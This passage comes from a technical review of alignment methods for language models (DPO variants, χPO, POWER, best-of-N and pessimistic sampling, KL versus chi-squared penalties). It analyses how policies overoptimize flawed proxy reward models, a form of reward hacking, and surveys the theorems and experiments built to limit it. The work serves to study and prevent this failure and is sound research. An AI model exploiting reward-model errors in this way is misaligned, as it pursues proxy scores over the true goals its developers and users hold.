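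Solving it directly is impractical for a language model, because every candidate policy has its own worst-case reward. Things get much easier if the order is reversed, so that the reward comes first and the policy is the best one for that reward. This is the closed-form policy from the derivation of DPO, written π_r here, and its penalized reward is β log Z(x). The average of r under π_ref equals β log Z(x) plus β times the average of log(π_r / π_ref). Subtracting the second quantity from the first cancels Z(x) and leaves

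−β × average under π_ref of log[ π_r(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ].

Minimizing this over r means choosing a reward whose policy gives high probability to responses from π_ref, and that is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Putting the preference term back gives the DPO+SFT loss:

DPO loss − αβ × average under π_ref of log π(a | x).

Barla and colleagues note that Liu's team suggested using the preferred responses in the dataset for the supervised term, and implementations commonly do this.

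Reversing the order is safe if the class of rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A class of neural networks is generally not convex, because the average of two networks' outputs is usually a function that no single network of the same size can produce.

### What goes wrong without convexity

Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when the reward class is not convex. Their example is the four-action problem they use to compare DPO and χPO, where the class contains only two rewards and so is not convex. When both rewards fit the preference data equally well, they also have the same supervised loss, because π_ref gives the rare actions equal probability. If the tie is resolved in favor of the wrong reward, DPO+SFT produces the same bad policy as DPO, for any α.

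They prove that when β is at most 1/(2 log n), DPO+SFT falls short of always picking the baseline action by at least 1/16, with probability at least 6 percent. With a larger β, it still has the shortfall that limits DPO, which shrinks slowly, at a rate of 1/log n. The baseline policy is well covered, with a density ratio of only 2, so a single-policy guarantee would have ruled this out.

The original max-min problem has a much better solution here. A policy that favors one rare action does badly under the reward that favors the other, so the best policy gives both the same probability. With n = 10 and β = 0.2, it picks the baseline 79 percent of the time and each rare action 8 percent of the time. Its true reward is 0.47 whichever rare action is valuable. DPO+SFT earns 0.22 or 0.75, depending on how the tie is broken. If the class also contained every weighted average of the two rewards,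 DPO+SFT would choose the even average and also earn 0.47.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that this kind of example has the policy change the probability of an action that never appears in the data. The objection is fair for a bandit with a separate parameter for each action, because gradient descent would not change an unseen action's parameter. In a language model, responses share parameters, so training on some responses changes the probability of others, though not necessarily in the way the example requires.

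### POWER

Rashidinejad and Tian give their own counterexample, in which the bad response appears in the data exactly once. The initial model picks uniformly among three responses, and the best response makes up more than half of the data. The bad response wins its only comparison with a probability of about 10 percent. When it does, DPO at any β and χPO at any β up to 1/3 score more than 0.15 below the best policy in the class, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Such an example exists for every sample size. The result doesn't contradict χPO's theorem, because the data did not come from the initial model. Rashidinejad and Tian do not prove this failure for DPO+SFT.

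Their method, POWER, keeps the max-min structure but replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, weighted by one over the response's length. The reference policy drops out of the loss. What remains compares the average log probability per token of the two responses, with a small correction for length, and adds a supervised term on the preferred response. Their theorem says that, up to constant factors,

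J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≲ (1/√n) × [ (C² + 1)(1 + e^R)² ι + log(L|V|) ],

where ι measures the complexity of the reward class, L is the longest response length in tokens and |V| is the vocabulary size. The coefficient C measures how well the data covers the comparator. It also depends on the reward class and a baseline policy, so it is not interchangeable with C^π.

The last term depends heavily on the length weighting. For responses of up to 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, log(L|V|) is about 19, whereas with unweighted entropy the term could reach about 24,000.

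POWER's guarantee has one practical advantage over χPO's in that the data can come from any model, because C measures coverage by the actual data. As with DPO+SFT, however, POWER's theorem is about the max-min problem, while its training loss comes from swapping the max and min. The two problems agree only under regularity conditions on the reward class, so the theorem may not apply to the loss used to train neural networks.

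The theorem also does not rule out training that makes the initial model worse. This can happen with DPO, χPO, DPO+SFT and POWER when the initial model is already the best policy in the class, but its best response is rare in the data and happens to lose. POWER's guarantee still holds in this case because it does not compare POWER with an initial model that the data covers poorly. To limit the damage, Rashidinejad and Tian adjust the labels during training so that rarely compared pairs have little lasting effect. They call the combination POWER-DL, for dynamic labels.

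### The gold-reward experiment

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on example summaries and dialogue responses to make the reference policy. Their gold reward was a model based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on human preferences for both kinds of text. It matched held-out human choices 75.2 percent of the time. They used it to label pairs of summaries from TL;DR, the dataset in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

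They then trained each method for two epochs at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with three random seeds. The baselines were DPO, DPO+SFT, χPO and a version of DPO that penalizes length. For each of 512 test posts, they drew two summaries from the trained policy and counted how often a summary's gold reward exceeded that of the dataset's preferred summary. They plotted this win rate against the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, as Gao and colleagues had done with gold scores.

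At β = 0.01, every earlier method except χPO overoptimized. DPO, DPO+SFT and length-penalized DPO reached their best win rates after 30 to 40 percent of the training data, then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. Huang and colleagues had also found that DPO peaked early, after about half an epoch, and that χPO resisted overoptimization at a low β. In this test, the same gold reward produced the training labels and judged the outputs, so a disagreement between judge and annotators cannot explain the decline.

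DPO+SFT failed even though it also has a single-policy guarantee, at least for convex reward classes. This may be because the supervised loss does little to discourage very large density ratios. When a policy shifts 10 percent of its probability to a one-in-a-million response, as in the earlier example, the supervised loss rises by only about 0.1 before weighting, while the reverse KL rises by about 1 and the chi-squared divergence by about 5,000. The supervised loss mainly stops the policy from abandoning responses in the data. Its weight also matters, and Nguyen and colleagues do not report tuning it.

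χPO's success goes beyond what its theorem covers. A 3-billion-parameter policy probably cannot represent the ideal policy for an 8-billion-parameter gold reward. The team also seems to have relabeled existing summaries, in which case the data did not come from π_ref.

Nguyen and colleagues single out χPO for not declining at β = 0.01, but they report the highest average win rates for their own method at every β.

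### Importance-weighted DPO

Their method starts from a diagnosis of why DPO drifts. Let ρ = log z₊ − log z₋, where z₊ and z₋ are again the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. For small ρ, DPO's loss is approximately

log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8.

The second term pushes the preferred response up relative to the other, and the third restrains the push. If both responses came from the current policy, the third term's gradient would point in the same direction as that of the reverse KL penalty. When the responses come from π_ref instead, the two gradients match well only while the policy is still close to π_ref. In a four-action example, Nguyen and colleagues found that the gradients agreed well at a large β but could point in opposing directions at a small β.

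Collecting new responses from the policy would fix this but would take considerable resources. Importance weighting instead reuses the old pairs and multiplies each pair's loss by w = z₊ × z₋. In the earlier example with three responses, the density ratios of A, B and C were 0.5, 2 and 13, so a pair of B and C gets a weight of 2 × 13 = 26. This pair turns up 0.5 percent of the time under π_ref and 13 percent under π, which is 26 times as often.

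Nguyen and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the policy's own responses if π and π_ref can produce the same set of responses. The estimate is therefore right on average over possible datasets, but the theorem does not bound the error on any one dataset and contains no sample size, comparator or coverage coefficient.

The missing error depends on the weights. When π_ref generates both responses independently, the average of w² is (C^π)², where C^π is the coverage coefficient of the policy being trained. This average is 8.3 for the policy in the example, but 10,000 for a policy that always gives C. χPO's bound does not include the learned policy's coverage coefficient, but here its square appears. Training also searches for the policy with the lowest estimated loss, which favors policies whose estimates are low by chance, even if the estimate is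 unbiased for every fixed policy.

The unmodified weights would be useless at the drift seen in this experiment, because they would vary too much for any realistic dataset to average out. At β = 0.01, importance-weighted DPO settled at a square-root KL divergence of about 5.5, or a KL of about 30. C^π is always at least e^KL, so the coverage coefficient was more than 10^13.

So Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights. Their printed formula takes the larger of w and a threshold, but the text describes an upper limit. The best cap they tested was e (about 2.7), with a win rate of about 92 percent. At that cap, the pair of B and C gets roughly a tenth of the weight that unbiasedness requires, so the theorem no longer applies to the method they tested.

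They attribute the method's success more to early stopping. As the policy moves away from the recorded responses, their density ratios fall, and so do the weights, so fewer pairs affect the updates and training gradually stops. This is useful because it requires no separate check of quality. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will stop at a good policy, and the team compared different caps on the same summarization task it used to compare the methods.

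### Results at the standard setting

Nguyen and colleagues also trained each method for one epoch at β = 0.05, the usual setting for DPO. For the Anthropic-HH dialogue dataset, they measured win rates against the preferred responses with a reward model and with a language-model judge. The paper labels the judge GPT-4, but its technical details list the smaller GPT-4o mini. For models trained on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, they report results on two standard instruction-following benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a win rate against a GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10. The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds.

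| Method | HH, reward model (%) | HH, GPT judge (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 ± 0.5 | 71.1 ± 0.6 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| DPO+SFT | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 66.5 ± 0.4 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| Length-penalized DPO | 83.9 ± 0.8 | 58.0 ± 1.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3 ± 1.5 | 67.2 ± 1.4 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 84.6 ± 0.6 | 74.0 ± 0.9 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

χPO has no clear advantage over DPO here. The reward model puts DPO, DPO+SFT and χPO within half a point of one another, and the GPT judge prefers DPO by about 4 points over χPO and 5 over DPO+SFT. χPO comes first on AlpacaEval and last on MT-Bench.

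The benchmark gaps are small, and the paper gives no error bars for them. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 6 percent has a standard error of a little under 1 point from the choice of prompts alone, which is nearly as large as χPO's lead over DPO. MT-Bench has only 80 questions. The GPT-judged win rates use 256 prompts per model, so each has a standard error of up to about 3 points, although the gaps between methods are less uncertain if all methods were tested on the same prompts.

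The choice of judge matters even more. Length-penalized DPO ranks second under the reward model and last under the GPT judge, and its two win rates differ by 26 points. These dialogue results also lack the main strength of the summarization experiment, which is that the same judge had labeled the training data.

Importance-weighted DPO does best on three of the four measures, but its developers ran the comparison and report no separate tuning for the other methods. The baselines share a β of 0.05, so their ranking could partly reflect how well that value suits each of them. The developers' description of χPO also doesn't mention the weaker link functions that Huang and colleagues used in most of their runs.

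### Tests with tuned baselines

Rashidinejad and Tian tuned their baselines. They tried five values of β for DPO, 25 combinations of β and supervised weight for DPO+SFT, and 15 combinations of β and clipping range for χPO. They also used validation data to choose the learning rate and number of epochs for each method. All models below are versions of Llama-3-8B. The figures are AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in percent, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

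| Prompts | Source of responses | Initial model | DPO | DPO+SFT | χPO | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Existing dataset | 8.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 11.1 | 29.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Existing dataset | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 13.2 | 23.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Initial model | 33.4 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 43.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Initial model | 33.4 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 44.3 | 46.9 |

On existing datasets, χPO trails DPO by 7 to 9 points. When the initial model generates the responses, χPO leads by 1 point in one case and ties in the other. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark with harder prompts, it leads by 6 points in the first case and trails by 4 in the second.

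This pattern fits χPO's theorem, which needs data from π_ref, but the strength of the initial models could also explain it. The initial models in the first two rows were weak and had much to gain from changing a lot. A strict penalty on large density ratios would limit that gain, a problem that Rashidinejad and Tian call underoptimization. Meta had already instruction-tuned the models in the last two rows. The source of the data and the strength of the initial model changed together, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The data in the last two rows also meet the theorem's requirement only partially, because a reward model picked the best and worst of 5 or 10 responses to form each pair.

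Tuning also removes the conditions under which χPO did best in both earlier experiments, a β that was too low or training that went on too long. This test tuned β and the stopping point separately for each method.

In the first row's setting, DPO lowered the model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 37.1 to 32.5 percent, a drop that AlpacaEval doesn't reveal. χPO raised accuracy to 41.7 percent and DPO+SFT to 42.1. Both methods with a single-policy guarantee did better than DPO here, even though one of them scored far below it on AlpacaEval.

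POWER beat DPO by 11 points in the first row and by 1 to 3 points in the others. The paper's headline gains over DPO, up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, come from POWER-DL, and the finite-sample theorem does not cover its changing labels. Some of the improvement is probably unrelated to the guarantee. SimPO, which also drops the reference policy and averages log probabilities over tokens, beat DPO by 7 points in the first row's setting, though it fails in Rashidinejad and Tian's first counterexample.

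Barla and colleagues ran χPO and DPO+SFT as baselines for PEPO, a method that gets its pessimism from disagreement between models. PEPO splits the preference data into separate parts, trains a DPO-style policy on each, and favors responses that all of the policies rate highly. It has a single-policy guarantee for problems with a finite number of prompts and responses, and this guarantee does not require knowing where the data came from.

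They trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from a mixture of other models, and measured win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval prompts. Each method was scored at its best epoch:

| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

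χPO is about level with DPO+SFT on the Llama model and 10 points ahead on Mistral. As in the summarization experiments, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select DPO's best checkpoint. This strengthens the case for methods that tolerate long training, because a developer may need a direct measure of response quality to know when to stop DPO.

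Barla and colleagues attribute PEPO's lead to the mismatch between the data and π_ref, which voids the other two guarantees. PEPO's own guarantee did not strictly apply either, because its theorem requires a number of policies that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible responses. For 30-token responses and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is more than 2,000 policies, while the experiments needed only two or three to prevent a decline. Barla and colleagues report that the gap between the methods narrows when π_ref generates the data, but they tested this in a synthetic bandit, not with a language model.

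## Best-of-N sampling and its pessimistic alternative

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from π_ref and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It trains no policy, and N is its only setting. This makes it a cleaner test of the theory than DPO or χPO, because the samples always come from π_ref and no policy class can exclude the ideal policy. The remaining source of error is the reward model, and the selection rule determines how much damage its errors do.

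*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this setting and proposes a replacement for Best-of-N, InferenceTimePessimism, which applies a chi-squared penalty when choosing a response. The analysis takes the reward model r̂ as given and measures its error on a prompt by ε², the average squared difference between r̂ and the true reward over responses from π_ref. Both rewards lie between 0 and R.

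Because of this error, no selection rule can guarantee a shortfall below √C · ε, up to a constant factor, where C is the comparator's coverage coefficient. This bound leaves open which rules come close to it.

### Why no density ratio can exceed N

Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N samples. The chance that a given response appears among them is at most N times its probability under π_ref, so the density ratio of the best-of-N policy to π_ref is at most N for every response, regardless of its reward score. With N = 100, a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under π_ref is returned with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

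The coverage coefficient is therefore also at most N and, by the same Cauchy-Schwarz inequality as before, the reward model overrates the output of best-of-N by at most √N · ε on average. A small N works like a penalty for leaving π_ref, but it also makes the samples less likely to include a good response.

### What a larger N gains and loses

The upper bound in the paper contains both effects. Once N exceeds a constant multiple of C log(R/ε),

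J(π_c) − J(best-of-N) ≲ R C log(R/ε) / N + √N · ε.

The term that shrinks as N grows is the error from having too few samples. To derive it, Huang and colleagues imagine a selector that knows the comparator's probabilities and imitates it by accepting or rejecting each of the N samples. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring sample from the same set, so its proxy reward is at least as high as the selector's. It can do worse than the comparator only where the imitation fails or the reward model is wrong. The imitation fails on responses that the comparator gives far more often than π_ref does, because N samples may contain none of them.

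With R = 1, C = 4, ε = 0.01 and the unknown constant set to 1, the bound is lowest at N ≈ 240, where it equals 0.23. At N = 10,000, the error term alone is 1, which is the whole reward range. With the best N, the bound shrinks like ε^(2/3) as the reward model improves, while the lower bound for all selection rules shrinks like ε.

Matching lower bounds show that a better proof could not remove either weakness. For every N there is a problem on which best-of-N falls short by about √N · ε, and another on which it falls short by about ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. One of the paper's constructions has only three responses. With ε = 0.05 and a decoy that π_ref gives once in 400 draws, it looks like this:

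| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.7475 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.2500 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Decoy | 0.0025 | 0.29 | 1 |

The reward model ranks the decoy just above the good response. Best-of-N returns the decoy whenever it appears among the samples, which gives these averages:

| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 200 | 1,000 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
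| Estimated reward | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True reward | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

This is overoptimization without any training. For a fixed problem, the loss levels off once the decoy is almost certain to appear among the N samples. The lower bound keeps growing with N only because it uses a different problem for each N, with a rarer and worse decoy as N increases.

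Real declines can be much gentler than the theorem's worst-case rate of √N. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, the harmful part is proportional to the KL divergence, which for best-of-N is about log N − 1. Going from N = 100 to N = 10,000 multiplies √N by 10 but log N − 1 by only 2.3. The theorem correctly predicts a rise followed by a fall, but its rate is a poor estimate of how steep the fall will be.

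### When best-of-N is nearly optimal

Best-of-N has a better guarantee if the comparator's largest density ratio, C_∞, is small. For N of at least C_∞,

J(π_c) − J(best-of-N) ≲ R exp(−N/C_∞) + √N · ε.

The imitator now accepts each sample with probability 1/C_∞, so the chance of rejecting all N samples falls exponentially with N. Setting N to about C_∞ log(R/ε) gives a shortfall of roughly √(C_∞ log(R/ε)) · ε. When C_∞ is close to C, this matches the floor except for the logarithm.

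The two coefficients can also differ greatly. In the construction behind the ε^(2/3) result, each response is four times rarer than the previous one under π_ref but only twice as rare under the comparator. After 20 steps, the average density ratio is still below 8, while the largest is about a million. Huang and colleagues expect large gaps for language models, whose probabilities are exponentials of their internal scores.

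### How InferenceTimePessimism chooses

InferenceTimePessimism aims to sample from the policy that maximizes the average estimated reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence. Unlike χPO, it needs no added KL term, because the reward is already known and zero probabilities do no harm. The ideal policy is

π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · max{0, (r̂(x, a) − λ) / β}.

Each response's density ratio is a linear function of its estimated reward, cut off at zero. The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

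The algorithm estimates λ from N samples by requiring their average weight to be 1. It sorts the rewards and finds the cutoff that satisfies this condition. Suppose five samples have estimated rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, with R = 1 and β = 0.1. The amounts by which rewards exceed λ must then add up to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If only the top response were above the cutoff, λ would be 0.4, but 0.7 and 0.5 are also above 0.4. With the top two above it, λ = (0.9 + 0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.55, which is consistent. Their weights are 3.5 and 1.5, so the method should choose them 70 and 30 percent of the time. Other values of β give a greedier or a more cautious policy:

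| Estimated reward | β = 0.02 (λ = 0.80) | β = 0.1 (λ = 0.55) | β = 0.5 (λ = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 70% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 30% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The last step is rejection sampling. The algorithm goes through samples from π_ref one at a time and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by M = (R − λ)/β, the largest weight possible. At β = 0.1, M is 4.5, so the algorithm accepts the response scored 0.9 with probability 78 percent and the one scored 0.7 with probability 33 percent. It never accepts the others. It returns the first response it accepts, which takes 4.5 draws on average. If it accepts none of the samples, it returns one more draw from π_ref.

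Five samples are enough to show the arithmetic but too few in practice. The theorem requires N to be at least a constant times (R/β) log(R/(βε)). Under that condition,

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≲ √C · ε + β C + ε²/β.

These are the same three terms as in χPO's guarantee, with the reward model's error in place of the statistical error from preference data. Setting β = ε/√C reduces the bound to the floor of √C · ε, up to a constant. As with χPO, the best β depends on unknown quantities, but no choice of N gives best-of-N the same rate even when C and ε are known.

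N does not appear in the bound, so drawing more samples cannot weaken the guarantee. Huang and colleagues call this property "scaling-monotonic". They note that measured quality may still fall with N if it starts above the guaranteed level.

In the three-response problem, β = ε/√C is 0.025. With this β, the ideal policy raises the decoy's probability from 0.25 percent to only 1.7 percent and earns a true reward of 0.99. Best-of-N's true reward peaks at 0.96 and falls to 0.29 as N grows. The method protects against a large N, but it still does worse if β is too small. With β = 0.001, the decoy's probability is 18 percent and the true reward is 0.87.

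### The experiments

Huang and colleagues tested both rules on questions with right or wrong answers: grade-school math problems from GSM8K, college math and chemistry questions from MMLU, and harder problems from MATH. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and repeatedly drew subsets from them. For the proxy rewards, they used four public reward models, ranging in size from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ArmoRM, with 8 billion.

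The main comparison was between best-of-N with N = 8,192 and InferenceTimePessimism with the same budget and its best β. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, relative to sampling a single response, with standard errors.

| Task | Method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pessimistic | 0.87 ± 0.94 | 5.61 ± 0.92 | 12.03 ± 0.90 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |
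| GSM8K | Best-of-N | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 13.12 ± 0.96 |
| MMLU | Pessimistic | −0.71 ± 4.76 | 14.29 ± 5.24 | 24.48 ± 5.55 | 21.12 ± 5.58 |
| MMLU | Best-of-N | −5.61 ± 5.50 | 7.57 ± 6.05 | 25.41 ± 6.10 | 16.20 ± 6.42 |
| MATH | Pessimistic | 3.41 ± 3.84 | 18.36 ± 4.02 | 41.47 ± 4.30 | 26.72 ± 3.98 |
| MATH | Best-of-N | 3.32 ± 3.98 | 15.36 ± 4.27 | 41.74 ± 4.35 | 21.72 ± 4.19 |

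The pessimistic method is clearly better only on GSM8K with OASST. Most of the other gaps are small compared with their standard errors, especially on MMLU, which had only about 200 questions.

Results for three more base models bring the total to 44 combinations of base model, task and reward model. The pessimistic method scored higher in 20 of the 22 combinations that used the two weaker reward models, OASST and Gemma-RM, but in only 8 of the 22 that used the two stronger ones. This fits the theory, since pessimism should help most when the reward model makes large errors.

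The pessimistic method helped mainly by preventing the losses that best-of-N caused. With OASST, best-of-N did worse than a single random response in 9 of 11 combinations, while the pessimistic method did worse in 3, each time by less than one standard error. The largest gap was for Mistral-7B on MATH, where best-of-N lowered accuracy by 20.1 percent (± 8.3) and the pessimistic method raised it by 10.3 percent (± 6.5).

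For Mistral-7B on GSM8K with ArmoRM as the reward model, the pessimistic method raised accuracy by 53.2 percent (± 1.8), less than the 63.7 percent (± 1.8) gain from best-of-N. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too conservative when the reward model already scores good responses too low.

### Best-of-N with a tuned N

The comparison is uneven because β could vary while N was fixed at 8,192, where best-of-N often performed worse than it did at smaller N. Huang and colleagues report in their appendix that best-of-N performs about as well as the pessimistic method when N is properly tuned.

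Adam Block, who co-wrote the paper, has since co-written two less favorable assessments. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) concludes that tuned best-of-N mostly did better in those experiments, either giving better answers or needing fewer samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes the chi-squared method as too conservative in practice.

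But tuning N requires a trusted measure of quality, and the best N can differ from one prompt to the next. The pessimistic method needs tuning too, but Huang and colleagues found that it overoptimized less than best-of-N across a fairly wide range of β. The experiments are therefore evidence that it protects against a badly chosen N, much as χPO protected against a badly chosen β, but they don't show that it raises the best achievable accuracy.

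Huang and colleagues suspect that the many ties come from the right-or-wrong rewards. Suppose the base model solves a problem 25 percent of the time, and the comparator gives the same correct answers in the same proportions but no wrong ones. Every correct answer then has a density ratio of 4, so C and C_∞ are both 4, and the gap between them that makes best-of-N suboptimal does not arise.

This explains why the methods tie when N is tuned, but not why they tie at N = 8,192. With C_∞ = 4 and ε = 0.1, the better guarantee requires an N of only about 9, and the √N · ε term keeps growing beyond that. In the three-response problem, C and C_∞ are also equal, yet best-of-N fails badly at large N.

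The ties at N = 8,192 more likely occur because the stronger reward models make few serious errors among their highest scores. Huang and colleagues plot the scores for one GSM8K problem on which ArmoRM rated the best correct answer above every wrong one, and in such cases drawing more samples can only help.

One could test the explanation by using rewards with more than two levels. Huang and colleagues suggest grading the correctness of a whole proof as well as its final answer, which should make C_∞ much larger than C. A gold reward model like the one Gao and colleagues used would also give graded scores. A fair test would tune both N and β on separate prompts, then check whether the pessimistic method gains an advantage when graded rewards replace right-or-wrong ones.

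The closest existing attempt is a trial that measured win rates on 128 AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Its results were too noisy to show a difference between the two methods.

### Later tests and a different measure of error

Yu and colleagues tested another form of pessimism. The chi-squared rule gives two responses with the same estimated reward the same weight, even if the reward model is much less reliable on one of them. Their method, "caution", instead estimates uncertainty for each response. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the reward.

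The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model and up to 512 samples. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the peak is the highest accuracy at any N.

| Task | Best-of-N, peak | Best-of-N, N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

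The penalty reduced the damage from a large N on every task. But the combined rule at N = 512 beat the peak of best-of-N only on GSM8K, the source of the penalty network's training prompts. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues found that the penalty favors answers in the required format, while the reward model often gives higher scores to long answers that don't follow the format. Answers were again scored only as right or wrong, so these results do not test the explanation for the ties. The main comparison also does not include the chi-squared method.

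*Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that best-of-N is especially vulnerable when the distribution of reward scores has heavy tails, meaning a substantial share of extremely high scores, and that more pessimism is needed in such cases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best setting of a sampling method, and reports significant gains over standard best-of-N. Yu and colleagues consider the gains from that paper's own sampling method limited.

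The theoretical case against best-of-N also depends on how one measures error. Huang and colleagues say that squared error may not be the tightest measure, so their bounds may be conservative. Sriraman and Block object that doubling every estimated reward changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-N picks. They instead count how often the reward model ranks two responses differently from the true reward, and they judge a policy by its win rate against π_ref.

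They prove that best-of-N with a tuned N is optimal by this standard, up to a logarithmic factor. A rare response with an enormous reward counts as one win, so missing it lowers the score much less than it would if the goal were average reward. Best-of-N can still overoptimize if N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top 1/M of the samples, which keeps density ratios at or below about M however large N becomes. In the three-response problem with M = 16, this rule picks the decoy 4 percent of the time and has a true reward of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the chi-squared policy.

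They also prove that, on some problems, even with the best β, the chi-squared method's shortfall in win rate is many times that of their rule. Their paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown how often real reward models produce such problems.

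## KL and chi-squared penalties in reinforcement learning

In best-of-N sampling, every response comes from π_ref, and selection can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under π_ref. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. The policy generates its own responses, an explicit proxy reward scores them, and each update can move the policy further from π_ref. How far it moves depends mostly on the penalty and on when training stops. The coverage argument favors a chi-squared penalty over reverse KL here too, but a fair test has to compare the two at the same distance from π_ref, or at least tune each one separately.

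### Gao and colleagues' test of the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence from the starting policy, and a stronger penalty only made a run level off earlier.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL. This is expected, since the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL. Gold reward did not measurably rise, so the extra proxy reward was essentially all error. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold, Gao and colleagues set it to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments.

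They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which slows the drift from the starting policy even without an explicit penalty. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

In this setup, stopping training at the right point would have worked as well as a KL penalty. The experiment did not include a chi-squared penalty, which might have raised the curve itself.

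### Large proxy gains at almost no KL

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail far more completely. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and study the case where the error has a heavy tail. They call a tail heavy if, for every s > 0, the probability of exceeding t is larger than e^(−st) once t is large enough.

Their construction raises the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses the same. The high-scoring responses then contribute at least c to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the ratio of their new probability to their original probability. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, t can be chosen large enough to make that logarithm small relative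 to t, so the KL divergence shrinks toward zero while the gain in reward remains.

Suppose the chance that a response from π_ref scores above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1, and let c = 10. The average proxy reward then rises from 1.5 to about 16.5 in every row of this table:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, π_ref | Chance of exceeding t, π | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
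| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.02 | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 50 million |

In the second row, 99 percent of the policy's responses follow the same distribution as the low-scoring responses of π_ref. The other 1 percent score above 1,000 but barely increase the KL penalty. If the tail fell like e^(−t) instead, a gain of 10 by this method would require a KL of about 10 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural) at every threshold in the table. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that with a light tail, a small KL permits only a small gain.

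That second theorem also explains why the true reward doesn't improve. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence cannot raise its average by much, however high the proxy reward gets. In this "catastrophe", optimization fails to improve the true reward, but it need not make the policy worse. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 can raise or lower their average by only about 0.01.

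A chi-squared penalty blocks this construction, as the last column shows. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gain in average proxy reward is at most √(C^π − 1) times the standard deviation of the proxy under π_ref, so a large gain requires a large C^π. But this protection requires the standard deviation to be finite. If the proxy exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5 under π_ref, the standard deviation is infinite and the chi-squared divergence also goes to zero as t grows, reaching about 0.005 at t = 10⁸.

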